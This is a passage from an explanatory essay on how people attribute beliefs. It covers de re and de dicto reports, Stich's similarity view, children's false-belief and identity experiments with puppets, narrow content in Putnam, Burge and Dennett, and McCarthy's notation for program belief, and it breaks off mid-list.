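- **Surrounding beliefs.** Boris and Marie both say "Abstract art is bourgeois". Whether they share a belief may depend on what else each of them believes about the bourgeoisie, or about abstract art.
- **Reference.** Tom, a modern American, says that Ike was a politician, and means Eisenhower. Dick, a Victorian Englishman, says the same about someone called Reginald Angell-James. Their states may be alike in other respects, but most people will say that they have different beliefs.

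Which similarity matters most depends on the conversation. Stich describes a colour-blind man called Peter. If we want to know how Peter sees things, it sounds wrong to say that he believes a ball is red. But it sounds right to say that he believed the safe lever was the red one if we want to explain why he pulled the wrong lever and caused an explosion.

Stich thinks even the verdict on Mrs. T can change. Suppose she sees someone she loves apparently receiving electric shocks. An experimenter tells her she can stop the shocks by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button, and Stich finds it almost impossible not to explain this by saying she believes McKinley was assassinated.

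This last case is less convincing than the original one. Mrs. T would press the red button even if she only remembered that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is true, as Bob might hold Alice's sentence about relativity true without understanding it. That would also explain her conversation, so we don't need to suppose that her belief about McKinley returns when the buttons appear. But a similar explanation won't work for Peter, who certainly knows what a lever is.

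Stich's example of Tom and Dick implies that the everyday concept of belief is "broad", meaning that what people believe depends partly on things outside their heads. Hewson, in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief*, reports findings that challenge this claim and so may count against the role Stich gives to reference. Stich relies mostly on what he and the people he asked find natural to say.

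### Borrowed categories

If a belief report compares the believer with the person reporting, two people may use the same sentence about the same believer to make different claims. Stich's eight-year-old son says that E = mc², though he knows hardly any physics. If another eight-year-old reports that the boy believes this, she compares him with herself, and they are much alike. A physicist who makes the report with her own understanding of the equation in mind compares him with someone very different. The child's report could then be true and the physicist's false. Stich can reply that conversation usually makes the intended standard clear, but on his account the truth of a report still depends heavily on the attributor.

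It also helps with believers who don't share her categories. Suppose a dog called Fido chases a squirrel down an alley and barks at the foot of an oak. We would naturally say that Fido believes the squirrel is up the tree. A sceptic points out that Fido would have chased a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel just as eagerly, and that he has little grasp of the difference between animals and plants, or between living and non-living things. If he chases one of these machines, does he wrongly believe that it is a squirrel, or rightly believe that it is a "furrel", Stich's invented word for everything Fido treats as he treats squirrels?

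Stich holds that "Fido believes the squirrel is up the tree" is true when only a rough similarity matters and false when the details matter. An observer can accept the report if she wants to know why Fido is barking, but not if she wants to know how he sorts the things around him, because "squirrel" is her own category and she is trying to find out whether Fido has anything like it.

With human believers, the attributor can sometimes borrow their categories along with their words. Stich discusses a report by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard that the Nuer people believe a cucumber used in certain sacrifices is an ox. An English speaker who tries to imagine sincerely asserting this will probably imagine having gone mad, and may conclude that the Nuer reason very differently. If she learns about their rituals and other beliefs, she may be able to imagine a sane person asserting it. But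 the more unfamiliar those other beliefs are, the less her words "cucumber" and "ox" will fit what the Nuer think. Anthropologists often keep the local terms instead and explain at length how people use them. Such a report stays close to the believer's own words, but listeners learn little from it without the explanation.

### Is "believes" ambiguous?

Most philosophers writing in the decades before Stich thought that "believes" has one sense in de dicto reports and another in de re reports. Stich denies this. He accepts that belief sentences may be ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity always comes from some other word. His view is plausible for Quine's "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". "A guard always stands at the gate" can also mean two things, that one guard never leaves or that there is always some guard there, and nobody thinks that "stands" has two senses.

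It is harder to say which names a belief report can use. Tom has heard of Eisenhower only as "Ike". In most conversations, people would accept the report that Tom believes Eisenhower was a politician. If Tom has just lost a quiz because he didn't recognise the name "Eisenhower", the same report sounds wrong. Stich says that "believes" means the same in both cases, but that the quiz makes it important what Tom would say or accept. He compares this to calling two paintings similar. A gallery visitor may truly call two portraits similar even though only one sitter wears earrings. An expert who called a Rembrandt and a forgery similar would take it back if the forger had left out the earrings. On this view, de dicto reports seem so exact because philosophers discuss them in settings where small differences in wording matter a great deal.

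This explains why people's standards change from one conversation to another, but it less easily explains why one speaker can combine both reports in one sentence. "Ralph doesn't believe that Ortcutt is a spy, but he does believe it *of* Ortcutt" makes sense, even though both reports occur in the same conversation. Stich could attribute the difference to the word "of" and keep a single sense of "believes". *De Re/De Dicto Revisited* argues against him that belief reports are ambiguous and that one of the two readings is primary in understanding what someone believes. Brandom would be closer to Stich, since he takes the two forms to be two ways of describing one belief.

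### A jacket like Malte's

One kind of report seems to be neither de re nor de dicto. The linguist Janet Fodor drew attention to it in 1970, and linguists now often illustrate it with the sentence "Adrian wants to buy a jacket like Malte's." The sentence concerns a desire, but belief reports raise the same problem. Its two familiar readings are:

(i) ∃x (x is a jacket like Malte's, and Adrian wants to buy x)

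(ii) Adrian wants it to be the case that ∃x (x is a jacket like Malte's, and Adrian buys x)

In (i), Adrian has picked out a particular jacket, which the speaker describes as like Malte's. In (ii), Adrian admires Malte's jacket and wants one like it, no matter which.

Now suppose Adrian has never heard of Malte. He wants a green corduroy jacket and doesn't mind which. The speaker knows that Malte has one, and her listener has seen it. She can truly say that Adrian wants to buy a jacket like Malte's, but (i) is false because he wants no particular jacket, and (ii) is false because none of his wishes involve Malte. The words "like Malte's" are the speaker's, so they have to be outside Adrian's desire, while "a" has to be inside it because he has no particular jacket in mind. But both are part of the phrase "a jacket like Malte's", which can't be both inside and outside his desire.

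The puzzle arises because the terms "de re" and "de dicto" combine the two questions that Recanati separates, whether the attitude concerns a particular thing and whose description the speaker is using. Two questions with two answers each give four combinations:

| | The description is Adrian's | The description is the speaker's |
|---|---|---|
| A particular jacket | A disputed fourth reading | De re, as in (i) |
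| Any such jacket | De dicto, as in (ii) | Fodor's third reading |

Many linguists account for the third reading by letting the speaker's description pick out things in the actual world while "a" stays inside the desire. Adrian then wants to buy one or other of the jackets that are in fact like Malte's. This works if the shops are full of such jackets. But suppose a tailor made Malte's jacket and never made another like it. Adrian, who still hasn't heard of Malte, wants a tailor to make him a green corduroy jacket. The report still seems true, although the description has no other jacket to pick out. The speaker seems to have replaced Adrian's idea of the *sort* of jacket he wants.

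The speaker can't replace Adrian's description with just any other. If Malte's jacket also has a large ink stain, and the stain is all a shopkeeper remembers about it, telling the shopkeeper that Adrian wants a jacket like Malte's would be misleading. The speaker's words have to let the listener identify the feature that matters to Adrian, even if Adrian would never use those words.

### Inferring a belief from two sets of beliefs

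Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, propose a single rule for all these reports. They start with a pupil called Mary, who has written two answers in a test:

- 2 + 2 = 1 + 4
- 1 + 4 = 7

Suppose Mary understands the symbols but has miscalculated. Tancredi and Sharvit think that someone could truly report that Mary believes 2 + 2 = 5, and also that she believes 2 + 2 = 7. It wouldn't be true to report that she believes i raised to the power i is real, because she has no concept of real or imaginary numbers.

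On the standard analysis, due to Hintikka, someone believes a claim if it is true in every possible world that fits everything they believe. No possible world fits Mary's arithmetic, so there is no world that fits her beliefs in which a claim could be false. She therefore counts as believing every claim, including the one about i. Even someone who makes no mistakes would count as believing every truth of mathematics, because such truths hold in all possible worlds.

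Tancredi and Sharvit propose instead that "Mary believes that p" is true, in the eyes of whoever is judging the report, if that person could infer p after accepting some of Mary's beliefs for the sake of argument. The judge may add beliefs of his or her own. For "Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5", the inference is:

1. 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 (Mary's belief)
2. 1 + 4 = 5 (the judge's belief)
3. So 2 + 2 = 5.

For "Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 7", it is:

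1. 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 (Mary's belief)
2. 1 + 4 = 7 (Mary's belief)
3. So 2 + 2 = 7.

The same rule accounts for Brandom's trial example. The defence lawyer believes that the witness is trustworthy. The prosecutor combines this with her own belief that the witness is a pathological liar, and infers that a pathological liar is trustworthy. She therefore reports that the defence lawyer believes a pathological liar is trustworthy. The defence lawyer rejects her premise, so he can't make the inference and rejects the report. A juror who hasn't yet decided whether the witness is a liar doesn't know whether to accept it.

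People can also differ over what a word means. Another character in the paper, Hal, thinks that "prime" applies to any number that is one less than a cube. He correctly works out that 26 is 3³ − 1, and says that 26 is prime and has exactly four factors. Someone who knows about his mistake can say, "Hal believes 26 is prime, but he doesn't believe 26 is PRIME." The speaker uses the first "prime" in Hal's sense and the second in the usual one. Tancredi and Sharvit call the reading of the first half "de translato". Hal's case resembles Davidson's case of the man who calls a ketch a yawl, except that Hal has explained himself, so the speaker doesn't have to guess whether he is wrong about words or about numbers.

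It is hard to say which of their own beliefs attributors may add. If the prosecutor could add anything she accepts, she could add "The witness is a liar" and infer it, and the defence lawyer would count as believing it. The judge who accepts both Mary's sums and ordinary arithmetic has accepted a contradiction, and in classical logic every claim follows from a contradiction. To avoid such results, Tancredi and Sharvit's proposal relies on a restricted kind of inference, which depends on the form of the sentences and doesn't allow every logical consequence.

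"Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5" may also mislead a listener even if the rule allows it. Anyone who hears it will expect Mary to write "5" when a teacher asks for the sum of 2 and 2. But she will probably write "7", because she will work out the answer with her own arithmetic, not the judge's.

### Are de re reports projections?

De re reports seem an obvious example of projection, since the attributor uses her own description in them. This explains why a de re report can change when only the attributor's information has changed, and why the prosecutor and the defence lawyer can agree about the believer's state of mind but disagree about how to report it.

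Using one's own knowledge to describe someone's belief is different from crediting them with that knowledge, which is the projection that psychologists measure, though the two are easy to confuse. A participant in Birch and Bloom's experiment who expects Vicki to look in the red container because her violin is there has credited Vicki with the participant's own knowledge. Suppose instead that someone says, "Vicki thinks that the container with her violin in it has no violin in it." This is true as a de re report, though it would be absurd as a de dicto one. The speaker uses her own knowledge of where the violin is to describe Vicki's belief, but doesn't credit Vicki with that knowledge. The report makes sense only if the speaker keeps what she knows apart from what Vicki thinks, so it is not an instance of the curse of knowledge.

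A listener can take the speaker's description to be the believer's, as the juror did with "pathological liar". The sentence often has the same form on either reading, so listeners have to choose between the two, which Zhang and Davidson describe as competing.

De dicto reports also involve projection. The attributor relies on her own sense of what is plausible to choose words she thinks the believer would accept. If Stich is right, she also uses a state of her own as the standard of comparison. With Fido, she supplies the category "squirrel" whether she reports that he believes *of* the squirrel that it is up the tree or that he believes *that* a squirrel is up the tree. Whether Fido has such a category matters only for the de dicto report, because in the de re report she uses the word just to pick out the animal he was chasing.

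Reporting a belief as being about a particular thing also doesn't establish that it is. The three steps that lead to the report about Ortcutt would also lead to the security officer's report about Helen, the shortest spy. Brandom accepts such weak reports and gives a separate account of beliefs that involve closer contact, which he explains through words such as "this" and "that", used by someone in a position to point. Whether Ralph is in that position depends on what has happened to him, not on how the officer describes anyone.

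A speaker can often separate her own contribution from the believer's by dividing the report. The prosecutor could have said, "He believes that the man who has just testified is trustworthy, and that man is a pathological liar." The jury would then have known which claim was the defence lawyer's and which was hers. She could do this because the defence lawyer had told the court how he thought of the witness. Fido can't tell anyone how he thinks of the squirrel. An observer can say that Fido believes something of the squirrel, and add that "squirrel" is her own word, but she can't replace it with a word of his.

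## Do people keep track of how someone else thinks of a thing?

An observer can sometimes work out how a believer thinks of a thing from what the believer has seen of it, even if the believer says nothing. The tasks with Sally's ball and Vicki's violin don't show whether people do this, because they concern an object's location. Neither Sally nor Vicki saw the object being moved, whereas Ralph thinks one man is two different men.

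Once an observer has learned that the man in the hat is the man at the beach, whatever she finds out about one applies to the other. To predict what Ralph will do, she has to separate them again each time, because Ralph doesn't know they are the same man. A person can know a thing under one description and not under another, a feature of belief that psychologists call aspectuality.

James Russell tested children on this in 1987. In one story, a man with curly red hair has stolen George's watch, and George doesn't know what the thief looks like. Russell asked whether we can say that George was thinking he must find the man with the curly red hair who stole his watch. Children find such questions difficult up to the age of six or eight, according to *Mental files theory of mind* (Huemer, Perner and Leahy, 2017). But the wording is hard to follow, so a child who gets it wrong may have lost track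 of the sentence.

### The die that was also an eraser

Apperly and Robinson (1998), in *Children's mental representation of referential relations*, used simpler questions, real objects and a puppet called Heinz. Apperly's doctoral thesis of the same title and year gives the results in detail. One object was a rubber die that was also an eraser. The child felt the die and learned that it was an eraser. Heinz only looked at it, so he could tell that it was a die but not that it was an eraser.

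Some children then had to say whether Heinz knew that the die was an eraser. Of the 21 five-year-olds in this group, 14 correctly said no. Others had to say whether Heinz knew that there was an eraser in the box, and only 3 of 22 said no. Results were similar for a ball that was secretly a present for Heinz. About three-quarters of the five-year-olds passed a standard false-belief task.

The question about the box also has a de re reading. Heinz knows something is in the box, and that thing is an eraser, so a child who understands the question this way is right to say yes. To find out how older people understand it, Apperly put the same question to 33 students aged 17 and 18. Twenty-five said that Heinz didn't know there was an eraser in the box, and 30 said that he didn't know there was a present, so most of them took the question de dicto. The children might have understood what Heinz knew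 but not yet learned how adults use such sentences.

The next experiment avoided this problem by asking what Heinz would do. He looked into two boxes, one containing the die and the other an ordinary eraser. He then needed an eraser, and the child had to say where he would go. In a control task, Heinz hid a pencil sharpener in one place, and while he was away the child hid an identical one somewhere else. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Children who guessed where Heinz would go would be right half the time.

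| Average age | Heinz doesn't know the die is an eraser | Heinz will go to the ordinary eraser | Heinz will go to the sharpener he hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years 9 months | 41% | 38% | 61% |
| 5 years 9 months | 81% | 50% | 87% |
| 6 years 9 months | 100% | 65% | 84% |

Most five-year-olds understood that Heinz didn't know the die was also an eraser, yet half of them said he would go to the die to get an eraser. Asking them first about what he didn't know didn't reliably help. Only the oldest group did better than chance, and only when Apperly combined the die with a second object, a ball with a bell hidden inside.

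We would expect a child who describes the scene in her own terms to perform at chance, because for her both boxes contain an eraser and she has no reason to prefer either. Apperly suggests that children of this age record two separate facts, that Heinz has seen the die and that he hasn't learned about an eraser, without representing both as facts about how he knows one object. Their own knowledge that the die is an eraser then determines where they say he will go.

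### Carrots, firefighters and blocks

Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed*, suspected that the task was hard for another reason. Two objects were erasers, so the child had to work out which one Heinz would have in mind when he wanted "an eraser". Even adults often have trouble with such ambiguous references. The researchers therefore designed a task with a single object, modeled on someone seeing Clark Kent enter a house and then Superman fly out.

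Susi, a puppet, puts a toy rabbit in a box and leaves. While she is away, the experimenter turns the toy inside out, which makes it a carrot. Susi comes back and watches the carrot go into a second box. The child has to say where Susi will look for her rabbit. The right answer is the first box, because Susi doesn't know that the carrot is the rabbit.

Of 20 four- and five-year-olds, 14 answered correctly on their first attempt, 15 passed a standard false-belief task, and 12 did both. Another group was given a version in which Susi knew that the rabbit and the carrot were the same toy. These children usually said that she would look in the second box, so the children in the first group weren't naming the first box out of habit.

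A child might think of the toy as a rabbit with a carrot hidden inside it, rather than as one thing with two descriptions. Rakoczy and colleagues raised this problem and ran a further study with different objects, including a pen that was also a rattle and a figure called Peter who was also a firefighter. The 26 children, aged three to five, again did as well on these tasks as on the standard one. Scores on the two kinds of task correlated at about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

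The pen test is less convincing than the firefighter test. The experimenter hid the pen in her hand while she rattled and moved it, so Susi never saw the pen leave the first box. A child could pass just by noticing that, as in any test about location. But Susi did see the firefighter move, so to answer correctly the child had to consider whether Susi knew who he was.

Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy (2018), in *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind*, removed differences in appearance altogether by using identical toy blocks:

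1. The puppet sees one block go into a box and another placed on the table.
2. The puppet leaves. The experimenter puts away the block on the table, takes the other block out of the box and leaves that one on the table instead.
3. The puppet returns and sees the block on the table go into the box.

The puppet should now think there are two blocks in the box, but there is only one, which the puppet has seen go in twice. In a matched version, the experimenter takes the first block out of the box and puts it away, leaving the second on the table. The puppet ends up with the same false belief about the number of blocks, without confusing one block with another. Fifty children aged three to six found the two versions equally easy, and those who passed one usually passed the other.

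Children could have passed both by counting the blocks that the puppet saw go in and ignoring the removal it missed. So in a second study, one block belonged to the child and the other to the puppet, and children had to say whose block the puppet thought was on the table. They couldn't answer this by counting, yet the 34 children, aged four to six, did better than chance. This is probably the best evidence that children who pass standard false-belief tasks can also keep track of an identity that someone else has missed.

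### Mental files

These results leave it unclear why children found Heinz so much harder than Susi. Huemer and colleagues explain the difference with mental files. A mental file is a person's record of one thing, kept under a heading such as "die" or "eraser". Recanati uses mental files to explain modes of presentation. Ralph, for example, has one file for the man in the hat and another for the man at the beach, and hasn't linked them.

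An observer also keeps files for the believer. A child who has learned that the die is also an eraser has a "die" file and an "eraser" file of her own, and knows that both are about the same object. When Heinz sees the die, she opens both files for him, although he should have only the "die" file. She leaves the note "also an eraser" off his "die" file, so she correctly says that he doesn't know about the die's second use. But when the experimenter asks where he will look for an eraser, she finds two "eraser" files for him and chooses between them at random.

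On this theory, the child makes her mistake when Heinz sees the object. She should avoid it if he sees the die *before* she learns that it is an eraser, because she then has only one file to give him. She should also avoid it if he never sees the die and only hears that "a die" is in the box, since those words open only a "die" file.

Huemer and colleagues tested this with 129 children aged about three to seven. The important group was the 70 who could say what someone falsely believed but failed a harder question about whether he would *think he knew* where the object was. In Apperly and Robinson's version, 47% of this group sent Heinz to the right box, compared with at least 73% in each of the other versions.

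The result counts against ambiguity as an explanation for the difficulty, because every version had two erasers. It also counts against the idea that children consult their own picture of the world when they answer. They always knew by the time of the question that the die was an eraser, but they answered wrongly only if they had known it when Heinz saw the die. They seem to project their own categories onto him as they register what he has seen, and then rely on that record.

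The firefighter case is harder for the theory to explain. Susi sees him move to the second box when the child already knows that he is Peter, so the child should open a "Peter" file for Susi with the wrong location in it. Perhaps the child doesn't because Susi already has a file that places Peter in the first box. Huemer and colleagues don't discuss this case.

### Can people track beliefs quickly without tracking descriptions?

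Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for following other minds. One is slow and flexible, and can represent beliefs, including how the believer thinks of an object. The other is fast, develops early and represents only what they call registration, a relation between a person, an object and the place where the person last encountered it.

Registration doesn't include how someone thinks of an object. If someone has registered Clark Kent leaving the house, he has registered Superman leaving it, because they are the same man. Registration resembles Quine's three-place relation, which leaves out how Ralph is thinking of Ortcutt. The fast system can predict where Sally will look for her ball, since she last encountered it in the box. But it should fail whenever a prediction depends on the believer not realizing that two people or things are the same,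 as when someone doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman.

Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this in 2013 by comparing where people looked with what they said, in a task about location and another in which a man wrongly took one object for two. According to Oktay-Gür and colleagues' summary of this and other studies by Low's group, adults and four-year-olds gave correct spoken answers in both kinds of task, and three-year-olds in neither. However, when the researchers measured where people looked in anticipation of what the man would do, all three age groups took account of his false belief about location but not his false belief about identity.

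Critics including Peter Carruthers, Gergely Csibra and Pierre Jacob replied that the identity task may just have been harder. It put a greater load on memory, and participants may have had to mentally rotate the object to work out what the man could see. If so, people might fail to anticipate his action in time even if a single system handled both kinds of belief.

The matched tasks with blocks were partly a response to this problem. Oktay-Gür and colleagues also gave 81 two-year-olds versions that didn't require them to speak. Someone tried to open a box, and the researchers used the way the child helped to infer what the child thought that person was looking for. The two-year-olds responded appropriately only in the version that didn't depend on identity, as the two-systems hypothesis predicts.

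Some infant studies suggest the opposite. David Buttelmann and colleagues (2015) found that infants helped a person differently depending on whether she knew what a misleading object really was, but only for some of the objects and some of the children. Oktay-Gür and colleagues think simpler explanations are possible, and point out that adults may not understand another such scenario the way its designers intended.

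It is also uncertain whether the fast system tracks beliefs about location. Rakoczy's *The Development of Implicit Theory of Mind* reviews a replication crisis in research that uses looking and other indirect measures. The two-systems hypothesis predicts that the fast system tracks beliefs about location but not beliefs about identity. If the successes with location don't replicate, the failures with identity are no longer evidence of a limit specific to identity.

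The case that de re attribution comes first in childhood therefore rests mostly on these disputed measures. Apperly and Robinson's results suggested that for one or two years after children can answer questions about false beliefs, they can attribute beliefs only in their own terms. The later experiments make this unlikely, because children of the same age do well on some identity tasks. Children probably acquire both abilities at about four or five, but for a while they still attribute to other people descriptions that only the children themselves know.

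### How adults judge the two readings

In the puppet experiments, the child predicts an action. Zhang and Davidson instead asked adults to judge belief reports directly. Participants read short stories and rated their agreement with a sentence about each, from "highly disagree" to "highly agree". In one story, Julie is judging a poetry competition and thinks a poem about the ocean will win. She believes Nicole wrote it, but Elizabeth did.

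Almost nobody disagreed with sentences that were true de dicto, such as "Julie believes that Nicole's poem will win the competition". When sentences were true de re, such as "Julie believes that Elizabeth's poem will win the competition", about a quarter of the ratings were "highly disagree", although "highly agree" was still the most common answer. Each of the 51 participants in the analysis rated two de re sentences. Fifteen highly agreed with both, and five highly disagreed with both.

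Responses changed when Julie had no idea who had written the poem. More than half of the ratings for "Elizabeth's poem" were then "highly agree", and they did not differ reliably from ratings for a version in which Julie expected Elizabeth to win but didn't know which poem was hers. In a final experiment, 54 people judged de re sentences in both situations. Nine people answered "highly disagree" twice when the believer had someone else in mind, but only one did when the believer was merely ignorant.

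Zhang and Davidson suggest that when readers see "Julie believes", they start thinking about the world as Julie sees it. If the story has already given Julie's name for the poem, the speaker's description, "Elizabeth's poem", makes them change their point of view. If Julie has no name for it, readers have only the speaker's description. The effect also varied between stories. Participants accepted "Mrs. Jackson believes that Grace's gift was sent by Mike" about as readily as its de dicto counterpart, perhaps because the sentence draws attention to who sent the gift.

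The linguist Katarzyna Jaszczolt argues that listeners take definite descriptions de re by default, because they usually want to know which thing the speaker is talking about. These ratings don't support a strong version of that claim. If de re were always the first reading, people should have accepted "Elizabeth's poem" easily whatever Julie thought. Most of Apperly's students also took the question about Heinz de dicto. But the stories told participants exactly what Julie had in mind, while real observers often have to guess this.

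Participants also judged sentences someone else had written and had no listener to inform. A friend who wanted to give Elizabeth the good news would probably tell her, "Julie thinks your poem will win", even though Julie thinks the poem is Nicole's.

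## Can beliefs be described entirely from the believer's side?

The friend who tells Elizabeth "Julie thinks your poem will win" relies on a fact Julie doesn't know, that Elizabeth wrote the poem. A psychologist who only wants to explain why Julie gives the poem a high mark doesn't need that fact. The psychologist might hope to describe Julie's belief without mentioning anything outside Julie, and to look up the poem's real author afterwards if needed.

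A description of a belief entirely from the believer's side would give what philosophers call narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines this as mental content that doesn't depend on the believer's environment. Content that does depend on it is called broad. Everyone agrees that beliefs often have causes and consequences outside the believer, but philosophers dispute whether narrow content exists.

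### Twin Earth and arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is XYZ rather than H2O. XYZ is his abbreviation for a long and complicated chemical formula. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water, and it fills the lakes and falls as rain.

Suppose a woman on Earth in 1750, when nobody knew the chemical composition of water, has a duplicate on Twin Earth. (The duplicate can't be exact, because human bodies contain a lot of water, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) Each says "Water puts out fires", and everything seems the same to both. Yet the woman on Earth is talking about H2O and her twin is talking about XYZ. If someone secretly brought a glass of XYZ to Earth and the first woman called it water, she would be wrong, though she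 couldn't know it. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what her words apply to. Other philosophers drew the same conclusion about her beliefs.

In *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy remarks that Putnam's example is chemically wrong, because no compound could differ from water and still fool a layman. But he adds that gold can be faked pretty well, which is enough for Putnam's argument. Two people who can't tell gold from an imitation could grow up alike, one surrounded by gold and the other by the imitation.

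Someone who wants to describe beliefs without referring to the observer's world could treat Twin Earth as a puzzle about de re reports. Each woman believes of the liquid around her that it puts out fires. The de re reports differ because the liquids differ, but perhaps the women think of the liquids in the same way.

A case that Tyler Burge published in 1979 is harder to handle this way. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it has made his wrists stiff. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagines that the man has the same body and the same history, but lives among people who use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community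 the man's remark would be true. He wouldn't believe that he had arthritis in his thigh, because neither he nor anyone around him would have a word or a concept for arthritis.

Here the difference affects the de dicto report. "He believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" is true of the man in the first community and false of the man in the second, although nothing inside him differs. One can object that the first man only misuses a word, as Davidson's companion may do when he calls a ketch a yawl. On that view, the first man's real belief is that his thigh has some ailment, which he wrongly calls "arthritis". Burge's best evidence against this is the man's reaction to the doctor. He says that he was mistaken about his illness and asks what is wrong with his thigh, instead of replying that he was using the word in his own way. But an observer can predict what the man will do before he sees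 the doctor without settling this, because in either community he will complain about his thigh and make an appointment.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines externalism as the view that the contents of beliefs depend partly on things in the outside world, and internalism as the view that they depend only on properties of the believer's body, such as the brain. Robert Stalnaker is a committed externalist who, according to the blog post *Stalnaker against internalism*, holds that even perfect duplicates may have different beliefs and desires, depending on which objects and properties have affected them. An internalist can answer that the duplicates do the same things for what look like the same reasons, and that psychology should be able to describe what they have in common.

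### Notional worlds

Dennett (1982), in *Beyond belief*, tries to say what they have in common without supposing that there are sentences in their heads. His proposal is to describe a notional world, an imaginary world that would make the believer's outlook correct. It works roughly as follows:

1. The observer considers the believer as he or she is now, and ignores where the believer is and how he or she came to be like this.
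2. She works out what sort of environment would best suit a creature with that internal organisation.
3. She describes that environment, which is the believer's notional world. Whatever is true in it gives the narrow content of the believer's beliefs.
4. Only then does she ask which real things, if any, match the things in the notional world.

The two women in 1750 share a notional world, which contains a clear, drinkable liquid that puts out fires. This liquid matches H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Julie's notional world contains a poem by Nicole about the ocean, and the real poem that matches it best is by Elizabeth. A child's notional world at Christmas contains Santa Claus, whom no real person matches, and presents, which are real. Ralph's contains two men, one in a brown hat and one at the beach, and Ortcutt matches both.

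The environment that best suits a creature is the one it is prepared for, not the one in which it would be happiest. A hedgehog would have an easier life without foxes, but its spines suit it to a world with them. Dennett allows for this, since the believer only has to be prepared for the world in question, even if it is a nasty one. The idea works less well for beliefs that prepare people for nothing. Someone who believes that a distant galaxy contains an odd number of stars is equally well equipped to live in a world where the number is even. Dennett could say that the odd-numbered world suits the believer better because he would win his bets there, but then we learn what his notional world is like mainly from his words.

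Errors of reasoning cause a different problem, because no possible world fits Mary's arithmetic. McCarthy solves this by treating notional worlds as partial worlds, which leave many things out and may have no consistent extension to a complete world. He says that when someone is wondering whether 189 is prime, it may be worth imagining a partial world in which it is. No contradiction appears in that world as long as nobody in it divides 189 by 3. This is a sensible amendment, but it makes a notional world less like a place and more like a list of things the believer accepts.

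David Chalmers develops a related idea in *The Components of Content* (1995), where he divides the content of a thought into notional and relational content. He thinks narrow content has truth conditions of its own. Many of its defenders had conceded that it can't be true or false, because on Twin Earth the same inner state goes with different truth conditions. In Chalmers's sense, the belief that water puts out fires might be true if the clear, drinkable liquid around the thinker puts out fires, and both women can believe this.

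### Tom and the two pizza parlours

If an observer can describe someone's notional world first and look for the matching things afterwards, it is doubtful whether psychology needs a separate category of de re beliefs. Dennett thinks it doesn't, and calls de re and de dicto beliefs "mythic phenomena". Ralph's state of mind would have been the same if the man in the hat had been somebody other than Ortcutt, so his belief is about Ortcutt partly because of a fact about Ortcutt. Believers do differ internally in how much they know about a thing, how clearly they remember it and whether they could recognise it. These differences are gradual, and Dennett sees no point at which a new kind of belief begins.

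In one of his cases, Tom is sitting in a Shakey's pizza parlour in Costa Mesa, California, where he has hung his coat on a hook by the door. Somebody drugs him and moves him to a very similar Shakey's in Westwood, where he wakes up without noticing the change. He sees a similar coat on a hook by the door and thinks, "I hung my coat on that hook."

An observer would have trouble listing Tom's de re beliefs. Tom believes of the hook in Westwood that he hung his coat on it, because that is the hook he is looking at. He also seems to believe of the hook in Costa Mesa that it is in front of him, because that is the hook he remembers using. If he decides that the hook is loose, the observer can't easily say whether he believes this of one hook, the other or both. Both hooks have affected him by ordinary causal routes, so Salmon's requirement of contact doesn't settle the question.

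For Dennett, Tom's notional world contains one parlour with one hook by the door. An observer who has described this world can predict that Tom will take the coat from the hook when he leaves, and that he will be puzzled if the keys aren't in the coat pocket. She can add that two real hooks each match part of the description, but asking which of them Tom's belief is really about won't improve her predictions.

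To match a notional world with the real one, the observer needs to know where the believer is in it. In Burge's example, someone sees a man in a red cap through fog, but there may be another man in a red cap in another fog. The observer can choose between the two men only by putting the watcher at the centre of the notional world and seeing who is in front of him. McCarthy says that correspondences in which the centres don't agree are also worth considering. Tom's case needs both kinds of correspondence. The hook in his notional world matches the one in Westwood if the observer lines that world up with the place where he is sitting, and the one in Costa Mesa if she lines it up with the place he remembers.

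Dennett's argument seems right about prediction, but it doesn't show that we can do without de re reports. The owner of the coat in Westwood will want to know whose coat Tom is planning to take, and can't learn this from a description of Tom's notional world. The relation to a real thing may also affect a believer's psychology over time. Ralph keeps learning about the man in the hat by watching Ortcutt, so what he believes next depends on what Ortcutt does. An observer who knows that the man is Ortcutt can anticipate changes in Ralph's beliefs.

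### How a program might record such beliefs

McCarthy, who wanted computer programs to reason about what people believe, liked the notional worlds in Dennett's draft so much that he wanted them on page 5 instead of page 50. But he thought Dennett should have spent more time on design. He held that people, dogs and computers have various relations to English sentences, formulas and abstract propositions, and that a program should use whichever relations are most useful for describing how believers behave. He saw no need to decide which notion of belief is the true one, or to say exactly when two propositions are the same.

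He notes that English has no good word for a belief that resembles knowing a telephone number. We have to say something like "Pat has a belief about John's telephone number". In the notation of one of McCarthy's own papers, a program can write

value(Pat, Telephone John)

for the number that Pat takes to be John's. "Telephone John" stands for the concept of John's number and not for the number itself. Suppose that John shares a house and a telephone with Mary, and that Pat doesn't know this. The two numbers are the same, but "Telephone John" and "Telephone Mary" are different concepts, so the program won't conclude that Pat knows how to ring Mary. It can also record that Pat has some number in mind without recording which. This gives the program an equivalent of opacity without anything as elaborate as a complete notional world.

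McCarthy couldn't decide whether artificial intelligence needed a solution to the problem of Tom and the two parlours, but he suggested how a program might handle it. Whenever a name occurs twice, the program assumes that it stands for the same thing both times unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Reasoning of this kind is "non-monotonic", which means that new information can make the program withdraw a conclusion. In Tom's case it works like this:

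1. The program has one name, "Shakey's", for the place where Tom hung his coat and the place where he is sitting.
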